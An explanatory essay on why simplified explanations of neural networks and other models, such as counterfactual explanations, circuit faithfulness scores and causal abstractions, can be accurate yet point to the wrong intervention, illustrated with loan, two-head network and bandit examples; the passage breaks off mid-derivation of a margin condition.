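# When simplified explanations of AI models point to the wrong intervention

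## How can an accurate explanation lead to the wrong action?

Researchers usually explain a neural network by describing a small part of it, such as a few internal components, a few learned features, or the inputs that weigh most in a decision. These simplified explanations keep some of the model's parts and relations and leave out the rest. People use them to understand a model and to choose an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input, an internal value or a weight, made to see or alter what the model does. For example, they may use an explanation to decide which layer to edit or which component to switch off. An explanation can match the model's ordinary behaviour exactly and still lead them to the wrong choice, because a relation it leaves out may make no difference in ordinary operation but matter a great deal after an intervention.

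### A loan application

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender's model that grants a loan when an applicant's annual salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and a $25,000 balance scores $200,000 and is refused. A common way to explain the refusal is a nearest counterfactual explanation, which describes the most similar applicant whom the model would have accepted. The model would have accepted someone with the same balance and a salary of $100,000 (33% higher), or someone with the same salary and a balance of $30,000 (20% higher). The balance needs the smaller percentage change, so an applicant who treats the explanation as advice will try to save another $5,000.

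Suppose, however, that people in this market save 30% of their salary. The balance is then 0.3 times the salary plus whatever comes from other sources. An extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the score directly and $1.50 through savings, since the model multiplies the 30 cents saved by five. Each extra dollar therefore adds $2.50, and a raise of $10,000 closes the $25,000 gap. The salary becomes $85,000, the balance $28,000, and the score $225,000. The raise is 13.3% (the paper prints 14%), so raising the salary now takes a smaller percentage increase than raising the balance.

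Everything in the explanation of the lender's model was true. Its *output fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation predicts the model's outputs when nobody intervenes, was perfect, because an applicant's current salary and balance are enough to work out the decision. Its *interventional fidelity*, which is how closely it predicts what happens after an intervention, was poor for one of the two actions. It correctly predicts the result of a $5,000 deposit, but for a $10,000 raise it predicts a score of $210,000 and a refusal, when the applicant would actually get the loan. Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, an action taken directly from a counterfactual explanation produces the predicted result if and only if the variables the person changes have no effect on the other variables. The deposit meets this condition because the balance affects nothing else here, but the raise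 does not, because salary affects the balance.

A *selection error* occurs when the explanation ranks one intervention first but the full model, here the lender's rule together with the saving habit, would rank another first. Poor interventional fidelity does not always produce a selection error. If cost is measured in plain dollars, an applicant who trusts the explanation compares a $5,000 deposit with a $25,000 raise, while the true comparison is $5,000 with $10,000. The deposit is cheaper in both comparisons, so the applicant still chooses correctly, even though the explanation is as wrong about the salary as before.

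The explanation and the full model favour different actions when *w* is between 0.2 and 0.5, where *w* is how hard it is for the applicant to add a dollar of salary relative to adding a dollar to the balance. The explanation favours the deposit when 25,000*w* exceeds 5,000, so when *w* is above 0.2. The full model favours the raise when 10,000*w* is below 5,000, so when *w* is below 0.5. Measuring each change as a percentage puts *w* at one third, because the salary is three times the balance. The paper's own cost measure divides each change by the range of the variable, which makes the deposit about twice as hard as the $10,000 raise and puts *w* near one quarter. Both values fall inside the range, while measuring in plain dollars sets *w* to 1, well outside it. Whether the explanation misleads an applicant therefore depends on how hard they find a raise relative to a deposit.

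In the loan case, the bad advice still works but costs more than necessary. Bad advice can also fail completely. In another hypothetical case from the same paper, a farming team is choosing a site for a rice paddy, and an explanation suggests higher ground for a better yield. Temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the move may leave the predicted yield unchanged.

Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on real German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the model had rated a risk, the counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. The causal method found that he could apply the following year for $800 less credit, which took 42% less effort by the paper's measure. Across 50 rejected applicants, following counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than the best action when the lender's model was a logistic regression,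 and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Some advantage was expected, since the paper proves that its method can never do worse if the causal model is right. The percentages are less certain because they depend on a causal model in which the researchers assumed which variables affect which and estimated the strength of those effects by linear regression.

In the credit examples, the omitted relation lies outside the model, in how people save or borrow. An explanation of a neural network's internals omits relations inside the model, so the researcher, unlike the loan applicant, can make the change, run the whole network and look at the result. But testing many changes this way takes a lot of computation. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact tests of single components need a separate run for every component on every prompt, and that the number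 of possible combinations grows exponentially. Researchers therefore use an explanation to narrow down which changes to test.

### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

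The components communicate through the *residual stream*, the running vector at each position. A head or an MLP takes the stream as its input and adds its output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ in a form that, leaving out some rescaling, comes to this:

stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

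When the formula is applied from the first layer to the last, the final vector is the input's own vector plus one term for every component. A component's own term may not be its full effect, because every term depends on the stream that came before it. Changing an early head changes its own term and also the terms of later components that take its output as input. Salary and balance have the same structure. A list of direct contributions is exact for the run that produced it, but it can badly mispredict what happens when someone removes an early head.

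Heads and MLPs are large units, and the individual neurons inside them often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers work with *features* instead. The survey defines a feature as a geometric structure, most often a direction, in the space of activations (the network's internal values) that corresponds to a concept and affects the related behaviour. One concept may have more than one such structure. For example, researchers have found a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that there may be other structures for refusal that no one has noticed.

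A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers credit with a given behaviour. Much of the work on circuits uses a task called indirect object identification, in which the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this well. Its circuit for the task is among the most studied.

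### Ways of intervening on a network

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average output over a dataset, or its output on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

*Activation patching* is more targeted. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". She runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values. She then runs it on the other, replaces one value with the saved one, and measures how much the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch affects only the components that handle the difference between the landmarks.

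The procedure runs in two directions. Take the Colosseum prompt as the clean one and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into the clean run and tests whether the answer "Rome" breaks, that is, whether the component is necessary. *Denoising* puts a clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether "Rome" comes back, that is, whether the component is sufficient. In the notation of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, *a* is the clean prompt, *a′* the corrupted one, and Y(*a*, M(*a′*)) is the model's output on *a* when the components M hold the values they take on *a′*:

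noising effect = Y(*a*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a′*))

denoising effect = Y(*a′*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a′*, M(*a′*))

The two numbers can differ completely. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both of them (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If the third needs only one of them (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone has no effect. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests could therefore conclude that A and B are irrelevant. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reported that, in models of up to six billion parameters, changes in the metric and in how the prompt is corrupted could also lead to different conclusions.

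*Steering* adds a vector to the activations, usually in the residual stream, while the model runs, without changing the weights. The vector is usually the average activation over examples that show a behaviour minus the average over examples that do not, scaled up or down. Patching and ablation replace a value, so its causes no longer affect it, whereas steering shifts the value and its causes still affect it. Karimi and colleagues made the same distinction in the loan example, where an applicant who borrows $5,000 from family still saves part of each salary. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that, as a result, a fixed steering vector has different effects in different contexts, depending on the activations it is added to and on how later layers process them.

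The result also depends on the *intervention point*, the place where someone makes the change. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compared steering at the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output in several models. Steering the attention output generally had weaker and less consistent effects, and steering very late layers could lower accuracy. The comparison used only 80 examples, so it is weak evidence for the finer differences between models.

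*Weight editing* changes the model permanently. In ROME, one of the best-known methods, the researcher corrupts a prompt, restores the clean activation of one MLP at a time, and finds which restoration best recovers the original answer. She then adds a small correction (a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row of numbers) to that MLP's output weights. She chooses where to intervene directly from a simplified explanation, "this layer stores the fact."

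### What a faithfulness score measures

The standard grade for a circuit is its *faithfulness*: how much of the behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define it as a ratio:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

The measure m is usually the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. If the gap is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 2.9 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model. The score can exceed 1 when the ablation has removed components that worked against the right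 answer. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the components that help performance and finding all components with an effect in either direction, so they split it into a separate measure for each. A score above 1 counts in a method's favour under the first aim but against it under the second.

To compute this score, the researcher ablates a large part of the network, but she compares the result with the output of the intact model. Faithfulness is therefore a form of output fidelity, and it can reveal little about the effect of an intervention. Suppose two heads form an OR gate, so either is enough to produce a behaviour. A circuit that contains only the first head has a faithfulness of 1, because the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. An engineer who relies on this circuit to stop the behaviour switches off the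 first head, but the output stays the same because the second head still produces the behaviour. A circuit with both heads also has a faithfulness of 1, but it would have led her to switch off both.

The reverse test reveals the problem by ablating the circuit and checking what remains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call their version *kill*, which reaches 1 when patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate component. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same idea for its *completeness* score, which should be 0 for a perfect circuit, while faithfulness should be 1. The single-head circuit gets a kill of 0 and a completeness of 1, the worst value on both scales.

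Real networks have this kind of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, a group of heads known as name movers is mainly responsible for indirect object identification, and a group of backups can take over from them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each group by itself, the backups had the larger effect, 0.74 against 0.14. They then measured the effects again while also holding various downstream components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate. This reversed the order, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The first ranking is still a direct measurement on the whole network, and it is the better guide for someone who can ablate only one group and must leave the rest to react. The second ranking suits someone who wants to know which heads normally perform the task, or who can also block the compensation.

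### The question in precise form

Whether an explanation misleads thus depends on which actions are available and how their results are valued. Suppose each candidate intervention *a* specifies where to make a change and how large to make it. Let V(*a*) be the value of what the full model does after *a*, taking into account side effects and the effort or expense of the change, and let V̂(*a*) be the value predicted by the explanation. Someone relying on the explanation picks the candidate with the highest V̂. This is a selection error if another candidate has a higher V, and the *regret* is the difference in V between the best candidate and the chosen one. For the loan applicant who measures changes in percentages, the regret is the difference between a 20% and a 13.3% change, or 6.7 percentage points of needless effort.

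This standard is less strict than full accuracy, since V̂ can be wrong about every candidate and still rank the right one first. It is stricter than output fidelity, which involves no intervention. Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an explanation may omit a detail, and causal modellers have developed formal conditions under which a simplified model leads to the same intervention as the full one. For explanations of neural networks, both reduce to whether the explanation leads to the same choice as the full model, given a set of candidate interventions and a goal.

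## When is it legitimate to leave a detail out?

Philosophers of science have long asked why chemists and biologists can explain so much while ignoring fundamental physics. They have proposed several criteria for when an explanation may omit a detail. But they designed these criteria to judge how well an explanation accounts for something that happened, and an explanation can do that well and still lead to the wrong intervention.

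### Conditional irrelevance

The philosopher Woodward (2018), in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, describes when a researcher may replace many lower-level variables with a few upper-level ones. Interventions first fix the upper-level variables. If further interventions on the lower-level variables, of a kind that respects those fixed values, never change the outcome, the researcher can drop the lower-level variables. Write *m* for a setting of the lower-level details, M(*m*) for the upper-level summary of that setting, and E(*m*) for the outcome when someone sets the details to *m*. The condition is then:

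if M(*m*) = M(*m′*), then E(*m*) = E(*m′*)

Chemistry comes close to satisfying this condition. As Woodward points out in *Downward Causation and Levels*, the forces inside an atomic nucleus matter to chemistry, because stable atoms would not exist if those forces were different enough. But a few quantities, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, capture whatever is chemically relevant about them. Given these quantities, further detail about the inside of the nucleus makes no difference to how atoms combine.

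A small made-up network shows how the condition can fail. Two attention heads, A and B, add the amounts *a* and *b* to a score. A later MLP responds only to A and adds another 2*a*, so the score is 3*a* + *b*. In ordinary text both heads react to the same word, so *a* and *b* are always equal. A researcher summarises the heads by their total, M = *a* + *b*, and finds that the score always equals 2M. The table shows what happens on a text where *a* and *b* are both 1.

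| Change | True score | Score predicted from the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Switch off A | 1 | 2 |
| Switch off B | 3 | 2 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1 whichever head an engineer switches off, but the score depends on which one she chooses. Woodward calls a manipulation ambiguous when its effect depends on how someone sets the upper-level value, as it does here. The explanation has perfect output fidelity, but the engineer cannot use it to decide which head to switch off.

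When conditional irrelevance holds, an explanation that is right about how E depends on M also ranks interventions correctly by their effect on E. The condition is sometimes stricter than a decision requires. For example, an engineer who can only leave both heads on or switch both off can safely use the total. The condition can also be too weak, because it covers only the outcome E, while the value of an intervention includes its side effects. The forces that a chemist can ignore are crucial to radioactive decay, so mass and charge may predict how two samples react with other substances but not which one is safe to store.

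Woodward only requires the condition to hold for almost all lower-level settings. Given the temperature of a gas, for example, the energies of its individual molecules make almost no further difference to its pressure. Allowing exceptions is riskier for someone who plans to intervene. In the two-head network, *a* equals *b* in all ordinary text, so the exceptions arise only when somebody switches off a head.

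A researcher whose summary fails does not have to go back to every weight in the network. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, builds on Woodward's condition to argue that independence from lower-level detail comes in degrees. She thinks philosophers have too often treated a science as either fully independent of physics or only apparently so. The discovery that matter is quantum did not revolutionise biology, yet if matter had been classical, atoms would have been unstable and biologists would have had nothing to study. On her account, only some lower-level details still matter once the higher-level facts are fixed. In the two-head network, the researcher can repair her explanation by recording *a* and *b* separately, while still ignoring how each head computes its output.

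### Proportionality

Another proposed criterion, *proportionality*, requires an explanation to cite causes that are "just enough" for their effects, with neither too little detail nor too much. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this requirement cannot pick out the right level of detail. She describes two explanations of why a car crashed on a bend. One contrasts the car's actual speed of 50 mph with 20 mph, at which it would not have crashed. The other contrasts going faster than 30 mph with going 30 mph or slower. The second seems better, but in both, one value of the cause goes with a crash and the other with no crash, so the requirement, taken literally, gives no reason to prefer either.

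Defenders might add that the cause should cover every possibility, which would rule out the explanation that mentions only 50 and 20. Franklin-Hall replies that this requirement would make the best explanations so general that they are nearly vacuous. The best explanation of the crash would then be something like "the car was speeding, or the road was wet, or the driver was angry", with every other possible cause added to the list.

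Woodward reformulated the requirement in response. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he describes proportionality as the extent to which causal claims represent the full range of dependency relations. The 30 mph explanation is now the better one because it covers speeds such as 25 and 40. The long list of alternatives does badly if someone treats it as a single cause, because speed, road and mood can change independently, and a single cause doesn't show what happens when only one of them changes. A table giving the outcome at every speed would do as well as the 30 mph threshold, so the new version permits the coarser description but does not require it.

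Suppose a driver wants to take a bend as fast as she safely can, and the car crashes at any speed above 30 mph. If she knows only that 50 is too fast and 20 is safe, she will drive at 20. Her regret, the safe speed she gave up, is 10 mph, even though everything she was told is true. Similarly, a researcher who tests a steering vector only at full strength and at zero may miss a weaker setting that would have changed the behaviour with less damage. A catch-all explanation has a different problem. "Some combination of components makes the model refuse" covers every possibility, so it doesn't identify where to intervene.

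Even in its new form, proportionality offers limited help with a large network. It favours explanations that represent more of the dependencies, but a network has far more than anyone can list, so researchers also need to know which ones they can leave out.

### Relevance to a contrast

Mechanistic explanations describe a system's parts and how they work together. Critics have objected that this approach implies more detail is always better. Its defenders answer that an explanation is complete when it includes every detail relevant to a specified contrast, which is the question of why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. A detail that makes no difference to that contrast adds nothing to the explanation, even if it is accurate.

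A model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To explain why it answers "Rome" rather than "Paris", a researcher needs the components that carry information about the landmark. If she wants to explain why it answers "Rome" rather than the Italian "Roma", she needs the components that respond to the language of the prompt. Each explanation can be complete for its own contrast while omitting the components the other needs. Whether it is a mistake to leave out the language components therefore depends on which contrast she is explaining.

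In activation patching, the choice of prompts determines which difference the patch tests. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both in English, so an engineer who wants the model to answer in Italian will look in the wrong place if she relies on a patch between them.

Someone choosing an intervention needs to know why candidate *a* would do better than candidate *b*, so a detail is relevant if including it could change which of V(*a*) and V(*b*) is larger. An omission is harmless if it lowers the predicted value of every candidate by the same amount, or if the error it causes is too small to reverse their order, as in the loan example when the applicant counted cost in plain dollars. But the same omission can become harmful when someone adds a candidate. In the two-head network, the total was good enough until switching off a single head became an option.

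### Useful falsehoods

Many simplified explanations also contain false statements. An *idealization* is an intentional distortion in a scientific model. For example, the ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. Sullivan (2024) explains in *SIDEs* that this works at low pressure and high temperature, where the interactions make almost no difference, but that physicists need a different equation at high pressure.

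Her example of a failed idealization is a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped. Such a distortion can reverse a decision. Suppose a road deposits 12 units of nitrogen on nature reserves, 5 of them more than 5 km away, and a farm deposits 10. The model would count only 7 units from the road. An official who relied on it and could close only one would close the farm, although closing the road would remove more nitrogen.

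Explanations of machine learning models also rely on idealization. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single decision by making many altered copies of the input, recording how the model classifies them, and fitting a simple linear formula that estimates how much each feature counted. A related method, SHAP, uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong because they do not work the way the original model does.

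The philosopher Will Fleisher defends LIME explanations by comparing them to the gas law. As Sullivan presents his argument, LIME simplifies the model, identifies the features that made a difference, and focuses on one causal pattern behind the decision. Scientists accept falsehoods that do these things, so a linear formula can give real understanding of a nonlinear model. This is a good reply to the complaint that any falsehood disqualifies an explanation, but it doesn't settle whether a particular LIME explanation has distorted something important. Sullivan also objects that Fleisher shows what the methods are meant to do without showing that they do it.

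Her framework, SIDEs (short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), is a way to check whether an idealization is legitimate. The evaluator starts with the purpose of the explanation, which might be to understand a decision, expose bias or advise the person affected, then identifies the kind of idealization and asks what justifies it. The evaluator next states the values behind the idealization and turns them into rules that an experiment can test. The last step is to check whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. An idealization can fail at any step, or because the steps do not fit together.

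Sullivan applies the framework on the working assumption that LIME and SHAP aim at *minimalist idealization*, which keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only the others. She considers several rules for testing this. Let *b* be the original model, *e* the explanation and X the full set of input features. Two of the rules are:

map: *e*(x) = *b*(x) for every input x

elimination: *b*(X − Y) = *b*(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant

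Under the map rule, a simplified explanation must match the model's outputs exactly. Under the elimination rule, removing the supposedly irrelevant features must not change the model's decision. A weaker version of either rule only has to hold with a high enough probability.

LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. The evidence against them on elimination is less direct, because she knew of no experiment that tested it. She relies on studies in which researchers manipulated the explanations, including one that hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Because those researchers set out to produce misleading explanations, their results show that the methods can fail, but not how often they do in normal use.

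An explanation can pass the elimination test and still be an unsafe guide to action, for the same reason as the single-head circuit in the OR gate. If a bank refuses anyone who has a low income or a past default, and an applicant has both, an explanation that cites only his low income passes. The test removes only what the explanation omits, and the bank would still refuse him without the default. But if he acts on the explanation and raises his income, the bank will refuse him again because of the default.

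Counterfactual explanations, like the one in the loan example, fail for a different reason. Sullivan notes that people use them to understand a decision, to contest it, or to find out what to do next. An explanation meant for understanding may leave out how one feature affects another in the world, especially if the model ignores it too, but advice on what to do next must account for these effects. Most methods for generating such advice don't try to model them. She considers later work by Karimi and colleagues, which allows for imperfect causal knowledge, a possible success. Explanations meant as advice can also leave out what someone needs to understand the decision. If an applicant's race had the largest effect on a decision, an explanation limited to things the applicant can change would hide the main reason for it.

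One remedy is to present advice as advice, so that nobody mistakes it for an account of why the model produced its output. Another is to use several methods together, each making up for the weaknesses of the others, as chemists do with two models of chemical bonding whose assumptions are incompatible. Sullivan reports that attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. She also warns that multiple explanations can confuse people, and that someone must decide how to weigh them when they conflict. This is a serious gap when choosing an intervention, because methods that recommend different changes leave the user without a ranking. Researchers could also develop a new kind of idealization suited to machine learning, but Sullivan insists that they would have to justify it, not just declare their methods successful.

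### Is faithfulness subjective?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's internal computations are a fixed standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful, even if the same explanation can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer match the network's real activations over some set of data. This is more demanding than matching outputs, and it doesn't depend on what the user wants.

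A faithful explanation can still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that the MLP in the two-head network responds to B instead of A. Because *a* and *b* are equal in ordinary text, her explanation gets every intermediate value right and counts as perfectly faithful over that text. An engineer who relies on it, wants the lowest possible score, and can switch off only one head will choose B and expect a score of 1. The score will be 3, whereas switching off A would have given 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations in this field to be causal and falsifiable, and an experiment that switched off one head would expose the mistake, though matching activations on ordinary data would not.

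The user's purpose still matters, because it determines which interventions are candidates and how valuable their results are. Once those are set, the network determines which candidate is best. For example, two engineers might use the explanation from the researcher who tracks only the total of the two heads. One wants the score as low as possible and may switch off either head or both. He can correctly conclude from the explanation that he should switch off both. The other wants to lower the score from 4 to 3, and the explanation gives her no reason to choose B over A. The explanation is therefore adequate for his purpose but not for hers. Anyone can check this by running the network with each change and comparing the scores.

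Whether a detail can be left out has a factual answer only once the user has specified a goal and a set of prompts. An engineer who wants a "safer" model, for example, must say how many harmless requests she would let it wrongly refuse to prevent one harmful answer. She must also say which prompts count, because switching off an attention head may be the best option on one set of prompts and the worst on another.

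## What guarantees that the simplified model picks the same intervention?

Causal modellers have a formal test of whether a simple model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Changing the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then making the matching change in the simple model. But a simple model can pass this test and still lead to the wrong intervention. To guarantee the right choice, we must also consider how valuable each outcome is and how far the top-ranked intervention is ahead of the others.

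### Causal models and their abstractions

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables and sometimes from random outside influences. This rule is called the variable's mechanism. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with the constant x and keeps all the other rules. In the loan example, setting the salary to $85,000 also changes the balance through the saving rule. Setting the balance to $30,000 replaces the saving rule and doesn't change the salary.

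A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for each activation and rules that come from the weights. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can measure and change these variables exactly, which they cannot do with the weather or an economy.

*Causal abstraction* is a relation between two such models. Geiger and colleagues begin with an alignment, which sorts the variables of the detailed model L into groups. Each group corresponds to one variable of the simple model H, and a leftover group holds the variables that H omits. For each group, a map turns the values of its members into a value of the simple variable. These maps yield a function τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω that translates interventions. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers:

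τ(state of L after *i*) = state of H after ω(*i*)

On the left, someone intervenes and then simplifies. On the right, they simplify and then intervene.

Any alignment can be broken down into three steps: drop some variables, merge others into groups, and merge some of their values. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden units:

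h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is half the sum of the three units. For the inputs 3 and 5, the units are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. To simplify the network, they drop h₃ and let the output depend directly on the two inputs. They then merge h₁ and h₂ into one variable that records only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting algorithm is easy to follow. It compares the two numbers and returns the first if it is at least as large as the second, and otherwise returns the second.

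They present this algorithm as an exact abstraction of the network. It is exact for changes to the inputs, but it fails when someone changes the comparison. When the inputs are 7 and 1, h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 0. If a researcher inserts these values into the run on 3 and 5, the algorithm treats the first number as the larger and returns 3, but the network returns half of 6 + 0 + 8, which is 7. They differ because the yes-or-no variable doesn't record the size of the difference, which the network uses. An abstraction is therefore exact only for a particular set of interventions, and anyone relying on it has to check that the set includes the ones they are considering.

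### Interchange interventions

Inserting values from one run into another, as in the last example, is an *interchange intervention*. In the network, the researcher does this by activation patching, which puts values from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The researcher also makes the matching swap in the simple model and compares the two results.

A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, S1, and then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, S1 is 4 and the total is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, S1 is 9 and the total is 15. To test whether a certain hidden unit holds S1, a researcher copies its value from the second run into the first. If it does hold S1, the network should now output 9 + 5, or 14. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis, and any other output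 counts against it.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested)

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the simple model correctly predicts the network's output after a swap. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. It is stricter than output fidelity. For example, the algorithm for finding the larger of two numbers matches the network on every input, but its interchange intervention accuracy is below 100% because the two disagree after some swaps of the comparison.

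A full check is possible only for very small tasks. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task with four shapes in two pairs, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable involves 6,561 combinations of base and source input, and swapping two variables from separate sources involves 531,441. Their code confirmed that the network passes the full check. For a language model, nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible swaps.

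Even a perfect score applies only to interventions that insert values from real inputs. The simplified model could still be wrong about the effect of setting a component to zero or adding a large steering vector, since either may produce activations that no input produces.

LIME, which fits a simple formula around a single decision, covers even less. Geiger and colleagues show that it amounts to a causal model with only two variables, the input and the output. LIME gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically, even if they work differently inside. It may help someone choose which input to change, but it can't rank changes to heads or layers.

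### An exact abstraction can favour the wrong choice

Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, studied whether a decision carries over from one model to another. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several actions with uncertain rewards and tries to find the best. In their version, the actions are interventions on a causal model. They proved that the best action in a detailed model may not translate to the best action in a simple one, even when the abstraction is exact. More data does not fix this, since the regret (the reward lost by not choosing the best action) shrinks to zero only if the translated action is the best one in the simple model.

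The first counterexample from Zennaro and colleagues swaps labels. Treatment 0 gives a good outcome 62% of the time and treatment 1 gives one 38% of the time. The simple model is identical, but the map between the models swaps the two treatments and also "good" and "bad". These swaps cancel out, so every probability matches and the abstraction is exact, yet the better treatment maps to the worse one. Zennaro and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and requiring the map to preserve the order of outcomes rules it out.

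In the second counterexample, the simple model keeps outcomes in order. The detailed model has three possible outcomes, worth 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The simple model merges the lower two into a single outcome worth 0 and makes the top one worth 1.

| Option | Chance of 1 | Chance of 1.1 | Chance of 1.2 | Average reward, detailed model | Average reward, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1.115 | 0.40 |
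| 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 1.100 | 0.45 |

The abstraction is exact because the simple model has the right probability of a top outcome for both options, 40% for option 0 and 45% for option 1. Option 1 is therefore better in the simple model. But option 0 is better in the detailed model because it has many middling outcomes, which the simple model treats as no better than the worst.

Following the simple model loses only 0.015 here, because the three outcomes are worth nearly the same. If the lower two were worth 0 and 1 instead, the averages would be 0.83 and 0.64. The simple model would be unchanged and still exact, but following it would lose 0.19.

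The same thing could happen to an engineer choosing between two steering vectors for a model that answers medical questions. An explanation might predict perfectly how often each vector leads to a fully correct answer. If it counts both vague and dangerous answers as incorrect, it can still favour the vector that produces dangerous answers more often. Checking conditional irrelevance only for whether the answer is correct would not reveal the problem, because that outcome doesn't distinguish vague answers from dangerous ones.

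*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a related example in which a simplification meets a standard definition of abstraction but turns a causal model that was valid for interventions into one that isn't.

Zennaro and colleagues also worked out when a choice does carry over. Their condition uses two quantities. The *consistency error*, *e*, is the largest gap, over all the candidate interventions, between the results of intervening then simplifying and of simplifying then intervening. The *reward discrepancy*, *s*, is the largest gap between the rewards in the detailed model and the same rewards after the map has relabelled them. Both use a distance between probability distributions (the Wasserstein 2-distance) that is never smaller than the difference between their averages. An action's average reward in the simple model therefore differs from its average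 in the detailed model by at most *e* + *s*. The sufficient condition is:

*e* + *s* ≤ ½ × (smallest gap between the best action and any worse one)

In the worst case, translating between the models lowers the best action's value by *e* + *s* and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The best action therefore stays ahead if the original gap between them is more than twice *e* + *s*. The published condition also allows the gap to equal twice *e* + *s*, but the actions could then tie, so the proof requires a strictly larger gap.

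In the second counterexample, *e* is 0 and the gap is 0.015, so *s* would have to be below 0.0075, but it is about 0.83. Much of this comes from scoring the simple outcomes as 0 and 1 when the real ones are worth between 1 and 1.2. If the merged outcome counted as 1.05 and the top one as 1.2, *s* would fall to about 0.04, still about five times too large. Option 1 would still score higher in the simple model, by 1.1175 to 1.11.

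### The margin condition

Zennaro and colleagues carry a choice from the detailed model to the simple one. Someone using an explanation goes the other way, picking the intervention that looks best in the explanation and making that change in the full model. They don't know the gap between the best two interventions in the full model, which the condition above requires. But they can see the same gap in the explanation, and a similar argument gives a condition based on that.

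As before, let V(*a*) be the true value of intervention *a* and V̂(*a*) the value that the explanation predicts. Suppose every prediction is within E of the truth:

|V̂(*a*) − V(*a*)| ≤ E for every candidate *a*

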